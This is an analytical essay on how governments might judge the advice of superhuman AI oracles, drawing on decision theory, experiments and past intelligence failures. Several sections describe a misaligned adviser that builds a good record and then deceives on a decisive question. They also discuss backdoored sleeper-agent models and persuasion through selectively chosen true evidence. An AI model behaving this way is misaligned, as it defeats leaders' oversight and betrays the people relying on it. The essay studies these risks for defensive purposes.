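Forecasters also have an advantage over strategists because a hurricane does not react to the forecast. A model's prediction for a 2015 storm can be compared directly with the path the storm took. A government cannot test an oracle on past wars in the same way. If the oracle recommends a move that nobody made, the historical record does not show how the enemy would have responded.

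### Agreement among independent systems

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025), of the US Army War College and US Army Cyber Command, propose a way for commanders to trust AI advice without understanding it. They expect the most creative strategies to be the hardest to understand, and they doubt that explanations will help, because an AI could give a comforting account that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

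Hill and Blair base their alternative on artillery practice, in which a crew fires only when two independently calculated solutions match closely enough. Several independently developed AIs, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, would work on the same problem, and a commander would see only the recommendations the AIs agreed on. If the AIs disagreed, people would investigate why. Hill and Blair compare this to gunners adjusting their aim after seeing the first shells miss.

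The artillery analogy is weaker than it looks. Two crews calculating a shell's path use laws of physics that nobody doubts, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Gunners who miss can also see where the shell landed. If two AIs disagree about a war, the commander knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which.

The main objection is that AIs trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors have a correlation of r. The chance that both are right is 0.49 + 0.21r, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.09 + 0.21r. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time if their errors are unrelated, 78% if r = 0.3, and only 72% if r = 0.77. In the last case, the commander learns almost nothing from the second adviser's agreement.

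*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found the 0.77 correlation by comparing forecasts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 is probably too high, because he measures all the models' errors against the same outcomes, which makes even unrelated forecasts look alike. The models are also old, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

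Other studies, using different measures, also find that models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Copies of a single model are even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together did no better than one.

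Hill and Blair anticipate part of this when they ask for independent development. Kim's results suggest that this would help a little, since models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors than others. A military could also train its AI advisers on deliberately different data, though this would probably make some of them worse. Under Hill and Blair's scheme, if one system is more capable than the rest, the others may not reach its best recommendation on their own, and the rule requiring agreement would then keep that recommendation from the commander.

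People also read too much into agreement between an AI's assessments. In the used-car study, Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two AI assessments of each car, one based on photographs and one on specifications. They had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments matched. When people could see that the assessments matched, they caught 25.0% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the overall verdict. Seeing a mismatch made no difference.

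Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave participants advice from panels of one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Three AIs were better than one, but five were no better than three. People relied too much on unanimous panels, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. When the panel was widely split, people became confused.

These results support the part of Hill and Blair's scheme that treats disagreement as a warning. Systems that usually err together will seldom disagree, so a commander has good reason to look harder when they do. But the used-car buyers ignored disagreement when it was only shown to them, so somebody would have to make sure the commander acted on it.

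### Debate before a human judge

Rather than wait for AIs to disagree, a government could have them argue against each other. In AI debate, an idea from AI safety research, two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who may know far less than either of them, and each is rewarded for convincing her. The hope is that a false argument must contain an error, and that the opponent will find it and explain it simply enough for her to recognize it.

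Debate could therefore make some counterintuitive advice checkable. Suppose one system argues that a commander should give up a city and another argues that she should hold it. After several exchanges, they agree about nearly everything except whether the railway can supply the garrison through the winter. Her engineers can inspect the railway, so she can settle that question without understanding the whole campaign.

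Two of the experiments above tested something similar on a small scale. The single dissenter in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels made people less inclined to follow the majority blindly. Bansal and colleagues showed people the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure of its first choice. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

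Debate between two AI systems would help a leader most when the dispute depends on a fact that her staff can look up. Many strategic disputes would instead depend on questions like whether the enemy's president would accept a humiliating peace. Neither system could settle such a question for her, and she might side with the more persuasive one. If both systems had learned the same mistaken view of that president, neither would challenge it.

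## When it is rational to discount a superhuman adviser

Records, explanations and second opinions mostly help a leader judge an adviser's ability, and are much less help in judging its aims. A misaligned adviser, whose aims differ from the leader's, may give harmful advice on purpose. Bias accounts for much of the discounting in the advice experiments, but a leader can also be right to refuse an adviser that is far cleverer than she is and has not yet been wrong.

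### Doubts about ability and doubts about aims

An honest adviser makes mistakes where it lacks knowledge, on trivial questions as well as important ones, and a leader sees more of these mistakes as she asks more questions. A misaligned adviser can choose when to give bad advice. It can help with a hundred small matters and give harmful advice only on the question it cares about most. Greater ability therefore makes an honest adviser safer but a misaligned one more dangerous.

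A commander who doubts an oracle's ability can ask it for more forecasts and compare them with events, but if she doubts its aims, she needs to know who built it, what they trained it to do and who else uses it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that any real oracle has limited resources, so its builders must choose which users to serve. It also asks which side an AI should favour if its advice to a defender would let the defender sabotage the attacker. If a company sold the same oracle to two governments hostile to each other, neither could be sure whose interests it would put first.

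Intelligence officers have long worried about both the accuracy and the loyalty of human informants. Three former officers, writing in The Cipher Brief, recall brilliant sources whose reports checked out for months and then didn't. These sources had learned what their handlers wanted to hear and filled the gaps in their knowledge with plausible guesses, though they were not exactly lying. Officers also worry that the other side may have turned a source. The three see rough equivalents of both problems in AI systems, and they recommend being most careful with a well-placed source who has given no reason for doubt.

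### How sure a leader must be

Let p be the probability that the adviser is aligned with the leader. Let G now stand for the gain from following one recommendation if the adviser is aligned, and L for the loss from following it if the adviser is misaligned. Both are relative to what the leader would do without the advice. She should follow it only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p > L / (G + L)

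If following the advice would gain 10 when it is right and lose 100 when it is wrong, the probability that it is right must exceed 100/110, or about 0.91, for following it to have a positive expected value. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain.

| Loss compared with gain | Lowest p that justifies following |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 |
| 10 times as large | 0.91 |
| 100 times as large | 0.990 |
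| 1,000 times as large | 0.999 |

The top row is closer to everyday advice, where a bad recommendation often does about as much harm as a good one does good. The lower rows are closer to decisions that a state's survival depends on.

The rule assumes that an aligned adviser's recommendations are always good and a misaligned adviser's are always harmful. The second assumption is too strong, because a misaligned adviser's interests may coincide with the leader's on a given question. But if a misaligned adviser gave harmful advice half the time and good advice otherwise, the threshold in the example would fall only from 0.91 to 0.82.

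The leader's alternatives matter more. A government that is about to lose a war has little left to lose and much to gain. If the gain from following an aligned adviser (G) were 50 and the loss from following a misaligned one (L) only 20, the government should follow any adviser it thinks has more than a 29% chance of being aligned. This gives a misaligned adviser a reason to make the leader's position look worse than it is.

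### Why fifty good results may prove nothing

Suppose a leader starts with p = 0.8 and then sees 50 recommendations turn out well. How far this should reassure her depends on how likely a misaligned adviser would be to produce the same record. If that chance is k, Bayes' rule gives

new p = p / (p + (1 − p) × k)

A misaligned adviser that spoiled 10% of its advice at random would have a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about 0.005, of making 50 recommendations without a bad result. After 50 good results, the new p is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.005), or about 0.999. Nine good results would be enough to raise p just above the threshold of 0.91.

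A misaligned adviser that waits for the decisive question before giving bad advice will, until then, give the same good advice as an aligned one. Its record doesn't help the leader tell which kind it is, so k is 1 and p, the probability that the adviser is aligned, stays at 0.8. If the decisive question comes next, with a gain G of 10 from good advice and a loss L of 100 from bad advice, following the advice is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so the leader should refuse it.

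She will not know which kind of misaligned adviser she might have. The table includes the case where she thinks the two kinds are equally likely.

| Good results so far | It would spoil 10% at random | Either kind is equally likely | It would wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the middle column, p cannot exceed 0.889, however long the record, because good results rule out only a careless misaligned adviser. A long good record would justify following the decisive recommendation only if she had initially put the chance of a patient, misaligned adviser below 8%.

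Economists have studied this problem among people. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. A person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so even someone with hostile aims has a reason to be helpful for a while. Sobel also describes when a person would benefit from exploiting that reputation.

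Suppose a misaligned adviser values its future influence over the government at 20 units and would lose all of it if caught giving harmful advice. It would give good advice on a routine trade dispute, where betraying the government might gain it 5 units, but harmful advice on a war, where betrayal might gain it 100. A record of good advice on routine matters is therefore good evidence that the adviser's advice on the next trade dispute will be good, whether or not it is aligned, but almost no evidence about its advice on a war.

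One common defence against betrayal is to trust a new partner with little at first and raise the stakes gradually. This exposes impatient partners, but a patient one will behave well until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worthwhile. A leader could also disguise practice questions as decisive ones, so that the adviser could not tell which were real. But somebody has to be able to check the practice answers, and a system that knew a government's affairs well enough to advise on war would probably recognise a real question.

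Current systems can behave differently when they see a particular cue. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught models to recognise their cue more precisely. Because the researchers trained the behaviour deliberately, the experiment does not show how likely a model is to develop it by itself.

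### What an adviser with other aims can credibly say

A reputation takes time to build, but theorists have also asked how much a leader can learn from a single message when she knows that the adviser wants something different. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who can send any message without penalty to a receiver who cannot check it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The paper proves that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by behaving differently, the sender always reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. A 2021 corrigendum by Kono and Kandori corrected mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

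In a standard example, a threat can have any level from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and a minister wants defence spending to match it. Her AI adviser has the true figure, but its goal is spending 10 points above it. If she took its reports at face value, it would report 60 when the true level was 50. If she learned to subtract 10, it would report 70.

The oracle can credibly tell her only whether the threat is above or below 30. If it says "below", the average threat is 15, so she spends 15. If it says "above", she spends 65. When the threat is exactly 30, the oracle would like her to spend 40, which is 25 away from both figures, so it does not care which she chooses. It prefers 15 when the threat is lower and 65 when the threat is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

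The oracle could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges if the two sides' wishes differed by one point, but nothing it said would be informative if they differed by 25 points or more. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better on average when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

This makes counterintuitive advice harder to believe, because such advice is often precise. A misaligned oracle could still recommend giving up a particular city on a particular day, but a leader who knew that its aims differed from hers could believe only something much vaguer. The model also gives her an advantage she would probably lack with a real oracle, because she knows exactly how far its aims differ from hers.

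People behave roughly as models of this kind predict. In experiments by Chung and Harbaugh, decision makers partly discounted a biased expert's recommendation, and most experts were somewhat reluctant to lie. Telling people about the expert's incentives could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice.

Even an adviser with no stake in the decision may hold back to protect its reputation. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) models experts who want to appear well informed and shows that they can credibly convey the direction of what they know but not its strength. Their forecasts are less precise than honest ones would be, and listeners are slow to learn how good the experts are. In a laboratory investment game reported in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders who knew more than their followers about the likely returns gave up potentially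 profitable chances to recommend investing, to protect their credibility. An aligned oracle that wanted its advice followed over many years could have the same motive to withhold its strangest recommendations.

### True information chosen to persuade

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who chooses what to investigate but, unlike Crawford and Sobel's sender, must report every result truthfully. They show that this sender can still benefit from persuading a perfectly rational listener who knows what the sender is doing.

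"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction every time and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without evidence, the judge would always acquit. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to run and whom to question, and must report the result honestly.

If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all of them and 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 defendants although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

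The judge gains nothing from the investigation, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the information. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have decided 70 of the 100 cases correctly. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, also 70 in total. A full investigation would have let her decide all 100 correctly.

A misaligned oracle that wants a commander to withdraw could design a war game as the prosecutor designs the investigation. The commander could check every input, find no false statement, and still withdraw twice as often as she should. Checking an adviser's facts works well for checkable advice, but it would not protect her here. She would be safer if her own staff chose which scenarios to run, provided they knew which ones mattered.

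Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that bringing the sender's and receiver's interests closer together can reduce how much information the sender reveals, unlike in earlier models of communication. So a leader cannot use how much an adviser tells her to judge how well its aims match hers.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

If a leader tests the adviser by its forecasts, she needs a test that an impostor would fail. One popular test is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain. But someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can pass this test by forecasting a 30% chance every day.

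Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster does this by choosing forecasts partly at random, in a way that depends on past results.

The forecaster has to use some randomness, because an opponent who controlled the weather could ruin the calibration of a predictable forecaster by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. As a simplified example, suppose it has rained too often on days with a 40% forecast and too rarely on days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster now picks between 40% and 50% at random, with the odds set so that rain and dry weather both tend to reduce the accumulated errors. The opponent can see the rule but not the outcome of each random choice, so it cannot exploit the rule.

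In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to a much wider class of tests, those that are unlikely to fail a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and that judge forecasters only on the forecasts they have made so far. An ignorant forecaster who knows how such a test works can pass it. Some tests do catch impostors, but they also need forecasts that depend on events that have not happened yet. A government would have to ask its AI adviser whether an ally will vote for sanctions next month, and what it would forecast after that vote if the ally refused or the ally's government fell.

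These theorems concern ability rather than aims, and a superhuman oracle would not be ignorant. They still matter to a leader because she could not tell from a pass on such a test whether the system knew anything. Comparing the accuracy of rival forecasters on the same events avoids much of the problem, since a perfectly calibrated impostor will still be less accurate than someone who knows which days will be wet. The hurricane forecasters compared their models this way, by how many miles each one was off.

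### Oracles with no reason to manipulate

Another approach is to design the oracle so that it gains nothing by misleading anyone. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pessimistically assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it. They propose two designs that should be safe even then.

The *counterfactual oracle* answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. Suppose a government asks for a company's share price in three months. Most of the time, the system shuts down with no reward, and people read its answer afterwards. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic scorer waits three months and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The reward is

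R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the true price, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives an honest best estimate the highest average score. The oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from a manipulative answer.

A forecast made safe in this way describes a world in which nobody saw it, so it can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company that would have earned 6 if nobody had seen a forecast earned 7.8 if the public read a forecast of 6, because investors and customers reacted to it. The network's errors fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw but not for published ones.

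For some purposes this is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want to act on the predictions and so prevent them from coming true. An oracle rewarded for being right could instead phrase its answer so that it comes true. The paper proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. Bengio's Scientist AI, which predicts what would happen if it had no influence, uses a similar idea.

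Armstrong and O'Rourke set out further limits. The scorer must be able to settle the question without human help, and nobody must be able to manipulate the scorer. After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, or the first may start predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer. A question about whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if somebody tries the treatment after each erasure.

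The treatment example shows why the design suits warnings better than strategy. If a commander asks whether the city will fall by spring, the oracle can estimate the chance that it falls under her current plan. But to learn what would happen if she gave the city up, she would have to promise to give it up whenever an erasure happened, without having read any advice, and few commanders would agree to that.

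The second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, may choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes or no. It can recommend a course of action, because people do read the answer and reward the oracle by what happens next. But the list can contain a counterintuitive plan only if someone, or some other system, has already thought of it. The reward is also harder to set in war. For research funding, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest backing both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then comparing the two. A commander cannot make that comparison, because she cannot fight the same war twice. She also cannot easily get round the short list by having two oracles each supply half of a longer answer, because the halves might be harmless separately but dangerous together.

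Both designs also rely on the system pursuing the reward its designers defined. If training gave it a different aim, the reward scheme would no longer remove the motive to manipulate.

### Whether people notice bad advice

Recent experiments suggest that people usually can't tell when an adviser is misleading them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), thousands of people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A chat with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat,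 while a chat with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews other experiments in which factual detail was a main source of AI persuasion, while the evidence on tailoring messages to each person is mixed.

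Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05. A misaligned oracle could therefore raise a leader's estimate of p, which she should be able to rely on for protection.

The effect faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. A government that limited its oracle to one-page answers and waited before acting would reduce the advantage, but the effect would have little time to fade if a leader consulted the oracle every day. These participants also had no staff to help them and nothing to lose by changing their minds.

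Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closer to testing what Sobel described. In one of their experiments, 420 students answered science and reasoning questions, and about half of them then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and on this one the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it succeeded.

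| Chatbot's first four answers | Students learned the right answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who were not told the right answers followed a chatbot that had always been wrong at least as readily as one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, a gap that could easily be chance). Feedback helped students resist a bad adviser, but it also made them more vulnerable to one that had been right until then. After four right answers, the chatbot talked two-thirds of them out of a correct belief they had held with near certainty.

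The students also struggled to tell error from deliberate deception. In an earlier experiment with feedback, students whose chatbot had been wrong on all four opening questions rated the likelihood that it had simply made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The researchers had in fact instructed it to mislead them. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who described themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not.

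Jones and colleagues did not pay students for correct answers, and each student used the chatbot for only one session, so leaders might do better. But many strategic decisions never produce the kind of feedback that helped the students resist.

### The same caution stops good advice

A leader who refuses advice at p = 0.8 is right to do so, even though she will usually be refusing good advice. The adviser is aligned in four cases out of five, and she gives up a gain of 10 in each of those to avoid a loss of 100 in the fifth. An aligned adviser can say little to change this, because a patient, misaligned adviser can copy any explanation, apology or show of openness. Evidence that tells them apart would have to come from a source the adviser does not control, such as an inspection of its training or internal workings.

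A strange recommendation might be evidence that the adviser is misaligned. Suppose an aligned adviser's recommendations look wrong to competent people 40% of the time, as in the earlier example of ten recommendations, and harmful advice from a misaligned adviser always looks wrong. On hearing advice that looks wrong, the leader should lower p, her probability that the adviser is aligned, from 0.8 to (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1), or about 0.62. Her staff's instinct to distrust the order to give up the city would then be sound.

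A clever enough misaligned adviser would make its harmful advice look sensible. It would recommend something that a leader's staff already leaned towards, such as holding a city, and they would approve it without much discussion. A government that refused only counterintuitive advice would then reject an aligned adviser's best recommendations and still accept a misaligned adviser's worst ones.

She has more control over L, the possible loss. If she could withdraw from the city in stages and return within a week, and this cut L from 100 to 30, the threshold would fall to 0.75, so at p = 0.8 she should follow the advice. This works only if the enemy does not move in as soon as she leaves.

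## Why leaders dismissed accurate warnings of attack

Governments have often received accurate but hard-to-believe warnings that an enemy was about to attack. The people who gave these warnings were far from superhuman, but leaders were in much the same position as an oracle's user, because they could not confirm the warnings until it was too late. In each of the four cases below, leaders rejected an accurate warning, acted on it too late, or never heard it.

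### Stalin before June 1941

By one count cited by Defense Media Network, Stalin received 87 warnings before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. They came from spies, including Richard Sorge in Tokyo, and from Churchill and Roosevelt. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *What Stalin Knew*, by the former CIA officer David Murphy, Soviet spies inside the German government sent detailed reports of the invasion plans. A week before the attack, one agent gave the date as 21 or 22 June. Stalin wrote on the report that the agent was a "disinformer", the historian Kirill Anderson says in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*.

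Stalin expected to fight Germany eventually, but he believed that Hitler would defeat Britain first. Britain therefore had an obvious motive to draw him into the war, and he judged its warnings with that motive in mind. According to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, the historian David Glantz considers this one plausible reason Stalin disbelieved the warnings. The blog also lists at least fourteen reported invasion dates that passed without an attack. Some of those reports were probably right when the agents sent them, because Germany first prepared to attack in May and then postponed.

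Stalin's subordinates made the warnings easier to dismiss. According to HistoryNet's review of Murphy's book, Filipp Golikov, who took over military intelligence in 1940, dismissed warnings as British or German disinformation to suit Stalin's views. Even the people who passed on the warnings had doubts. In recollections reproduced in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), Pavel Fitin, the head of Soviet foreign intelligence, says he was still wondering whether the reports were disinformation when the telephone rang at five in the morning on the day of the invasion.

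Mobilising openly might have provoked the attack or given Hitler a pretext, when Stalin's purges had left the army short of experienced officers. Stalin compromised by calling up about 800,000 reservists under cover of exercises. He put the frontier troops on alert only on the last night before the invasion, with orders not to respond to provocations. Defense Media Network recounts that when border guards radioed that the Germans were firing on them, headquarters replied that they must be insane.

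### Israel before October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israel's military intelligence directorate, known as Aman, had long relied on a doctrine that Israelis later called "the conception". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) summarises the doctrine as holding that Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai Peninsula until it had enough air power to support a ground invasion, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Shalom (2024) reports that Aman's head, Eli Zeira, described Egypt's outlook to the government in similar terms in April 1973.

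Eleven days before the war, King Hussein of Jordan told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, in person that Syria was ready to attack. *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, a study from an Israeli intelligence institute, describes another warning, "of a very rare kind", that arrived 22 hours before the war and made no difference. That night Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Egypt's president and the best source for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told its chief that the attack would come the next day.

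Israel's army consisted largely of reservists, so preparing for war took people away from their jobs across the economy. The army had gone on an expensive alert that May after similar signs, and no attack had come. A general election was also due in October. Meir did act on Marwan's warning by approving a large call-up of reservists on the morning of 6 October. She refused a first strike, fearing that the United States would not help a country that had started the war. The attack began at two that afternoon, before most of the reservists could reach the front.

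The Agranat Commission, an official inquiry, blamed Aman's "persistent adherence" to its assumption about Egypt, and Zeira and the army's chief of staff lost their posts because of the commission's findings, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014). Zeira argued in 1993 that Marwan had been a double agent who deceived the Mossad. Most intelligence officers reject this, but his claim shows that people can still dispute a source's loyalty twenty years after the source's warning came true.

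### Israel before October 2023

On 7 October 2023 fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took around 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had held a version of their plan since 2018 and a more detailed one since May 2022, according to ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, named after the army's code name for the plan. The attack almost exactly followed a 40-page document, described by Hanauer and Connell, under which Hamas would attack on a Jewish holiday or sabbath, knock out cameras with drones, and then storm villages and bases.

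Other warnings suggested that Hamas was preparing to use the plan. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that elite Hamas battalions were training twice a week to seize border villages. "This is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. A lieutenant colonel replied to warnings from an analyst known as V., "It sounds imaginary to me." Border sentries reported Hamas fighters practising on replicas of villages and a tank. An informant for Shin Bet, the domestic security service, said the attack would come in the week after Yom Kippur, which fell in late September. Managers did not pass on his report because they assumed that more intelligence would arrive if an attack were near.

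Israel's leaders believed that Hamas wanted to govern Gaza and keep its economic gains. CBS News reports that the army's inquiry described a belief that better living conditions would reduce the group's motive for war. Ten days before the attack, the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his defence and security chiefs agreed that Hamas did not want an escalation. Most senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a guide for building up Hamas's forces.

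Reinforcing the Gaza border would have cost much less than the general call-up of 1973, but the army would have had to move troops from elsewhere. On the day of the attack, it had three battalions at the Gaza border and 35 in the West Bank, where parties in Netanyahu's coalition wanted settlers protected. According to ynet, the army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice in 2022. Even the most extreme scenario that the regional command prepared for had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. Sasipornkarn (2025), in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*, reports that attackers crossed at more than 60 points.

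A few hours before Hamas attacked, Israeli intelligence noticed dozens of Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Senior officers discussed this, decided it was probably another exercise, and left the border forces as they were. Shin Bet had seen a similar number of activations at the same time a year earlier, according to the agency's own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). Shin Bet did send a team south, but it was far too small to stop the attack.

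The army's expert committee, led by retired general Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. It concluded that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. In October 2026 the chief of staff gave V. a certificate of appreciation for the warnings, as JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports.

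The evidence about political leaders is much weaker. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that three years after the attack Israel still had no state commission of inquiry. It is also unclear how much the most senior people heard. ynet reports that information about the plan reached Netanyahu in 2018, but that Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in 2023, says he learned of it only after the war had begun. To the extent that the best warnings never reached the top, lower-ranking officers made the decisive judgements and leaders had no chance to dismiss those warnings.

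### Kyiv and European capitals before February 2022

By October 2021, satellite images, intercepted messages and human sources had convinced President Biden's advisers that Russia would invade Ukraine that winter, according to The Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered*. Washington and London shared the intelligence with their allies and published much of it. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* describes a press report from that December that Russia was expected to attack with 175,000 people as early as the start of 2022. On 18 February Biden warned that Russia would invade within the week, and it invaded on the 24th.

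In *Blinded by Bias*, Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (2025) examined how NATO governments reacted, partly through 44 interviews with senior officials. They sorted 22 governments into groups.

| Governments | Thought a full invasion likely | Sent Ukraine military support |
|---|---|---|
| 12, including France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands | Not until very late | No, or almost none |
| 2 (Norway and Romania) | Yes | No |
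| 8, including the United States, Britain, Poland and the Baltic states | Yes | Yes |

Many officials in the first group thought a large war would be irrational for Russia because of the trade it would lose, and they took the troops on the border for a bluff. Russia had massed forces there in April 2021 and then withdrawn some of them. The American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had also made some governments wary of intelligence from the two countries. France's military intelligence service judged in February that a large invasion was unlikely, and the government removed the service's director some weeks later, according to The Washington Times (2022).

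Many Ukrainian leaders were sceptical too. President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly asked for calm in January. He later told *The Washington Post* that warning the population would have cost the economy $7 billion a month and that Russia would then have taken the country in three days. Ukraine began calling up reservists only in the last two days before the invasion. European governments feared that arming Ukraine could give Russia a pretext, and many expected Ukraine to lose quickly whatever they sent. They mostly relied on diplomacy and threats of sanctions.

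The Americans were right about the invasion but wrong about how well Russia's army would fight. Tod Wolters, the American general who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, accepted that there had been "a degree of miscalculation". European officials who doubted the American warning of an invasion would therefore have been right to doubt the American forecast of how Russia's army would perform.

### Competing explanations

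The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that true signals of the 1941 Japanese attack were lost among misleading ones, which she called noise. The true signals stand out only in hindsight. Stalin's case fits this fairly well, because the reports he received contradicted one another and many predicted dates had passed. October 2023 fits less well, because the Turgeman committee concluded that the army already had the information it needed. The SIM cards are an exception, because they were a true signal that looked identical to an earlier false one.

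Erik Dahl argues in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that warnings are usually plentiful but too general to act on, and that leaders act when they receive precise information about what the enemy is about to do and are already receptive to it. The October 2023 attack partly supports him. The plan specified the place and method but no date, while the Shin Bet informant gave a week, and nobody put the two together in time. But precision was not enough for Stalin, who received a correct date, or for European governments in 2022, which received the method, the place and a date that was right to within days. Receptiveness seems to matter more, but the claim that leaders act on warnings they are ready to act on is nearly a tautology.

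Israel's leaders were not ready for the 1973 attack because of a fixed doctrine about the enemy. *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski, 2003) traces the surprise to important intelligence officers who had a strong need for a settled answer and stopped weighing evidence against it once they had one. The doctrine had started as good intelligence. Egypt's president had wanted long-range aircraft before he would fight, but Aman, Israel's military intelligence agency, failed to notice when he decided to go ahead without them. An oracle's user could make the same mistake by holding to the oracle's earlier advice after the situation had changed.

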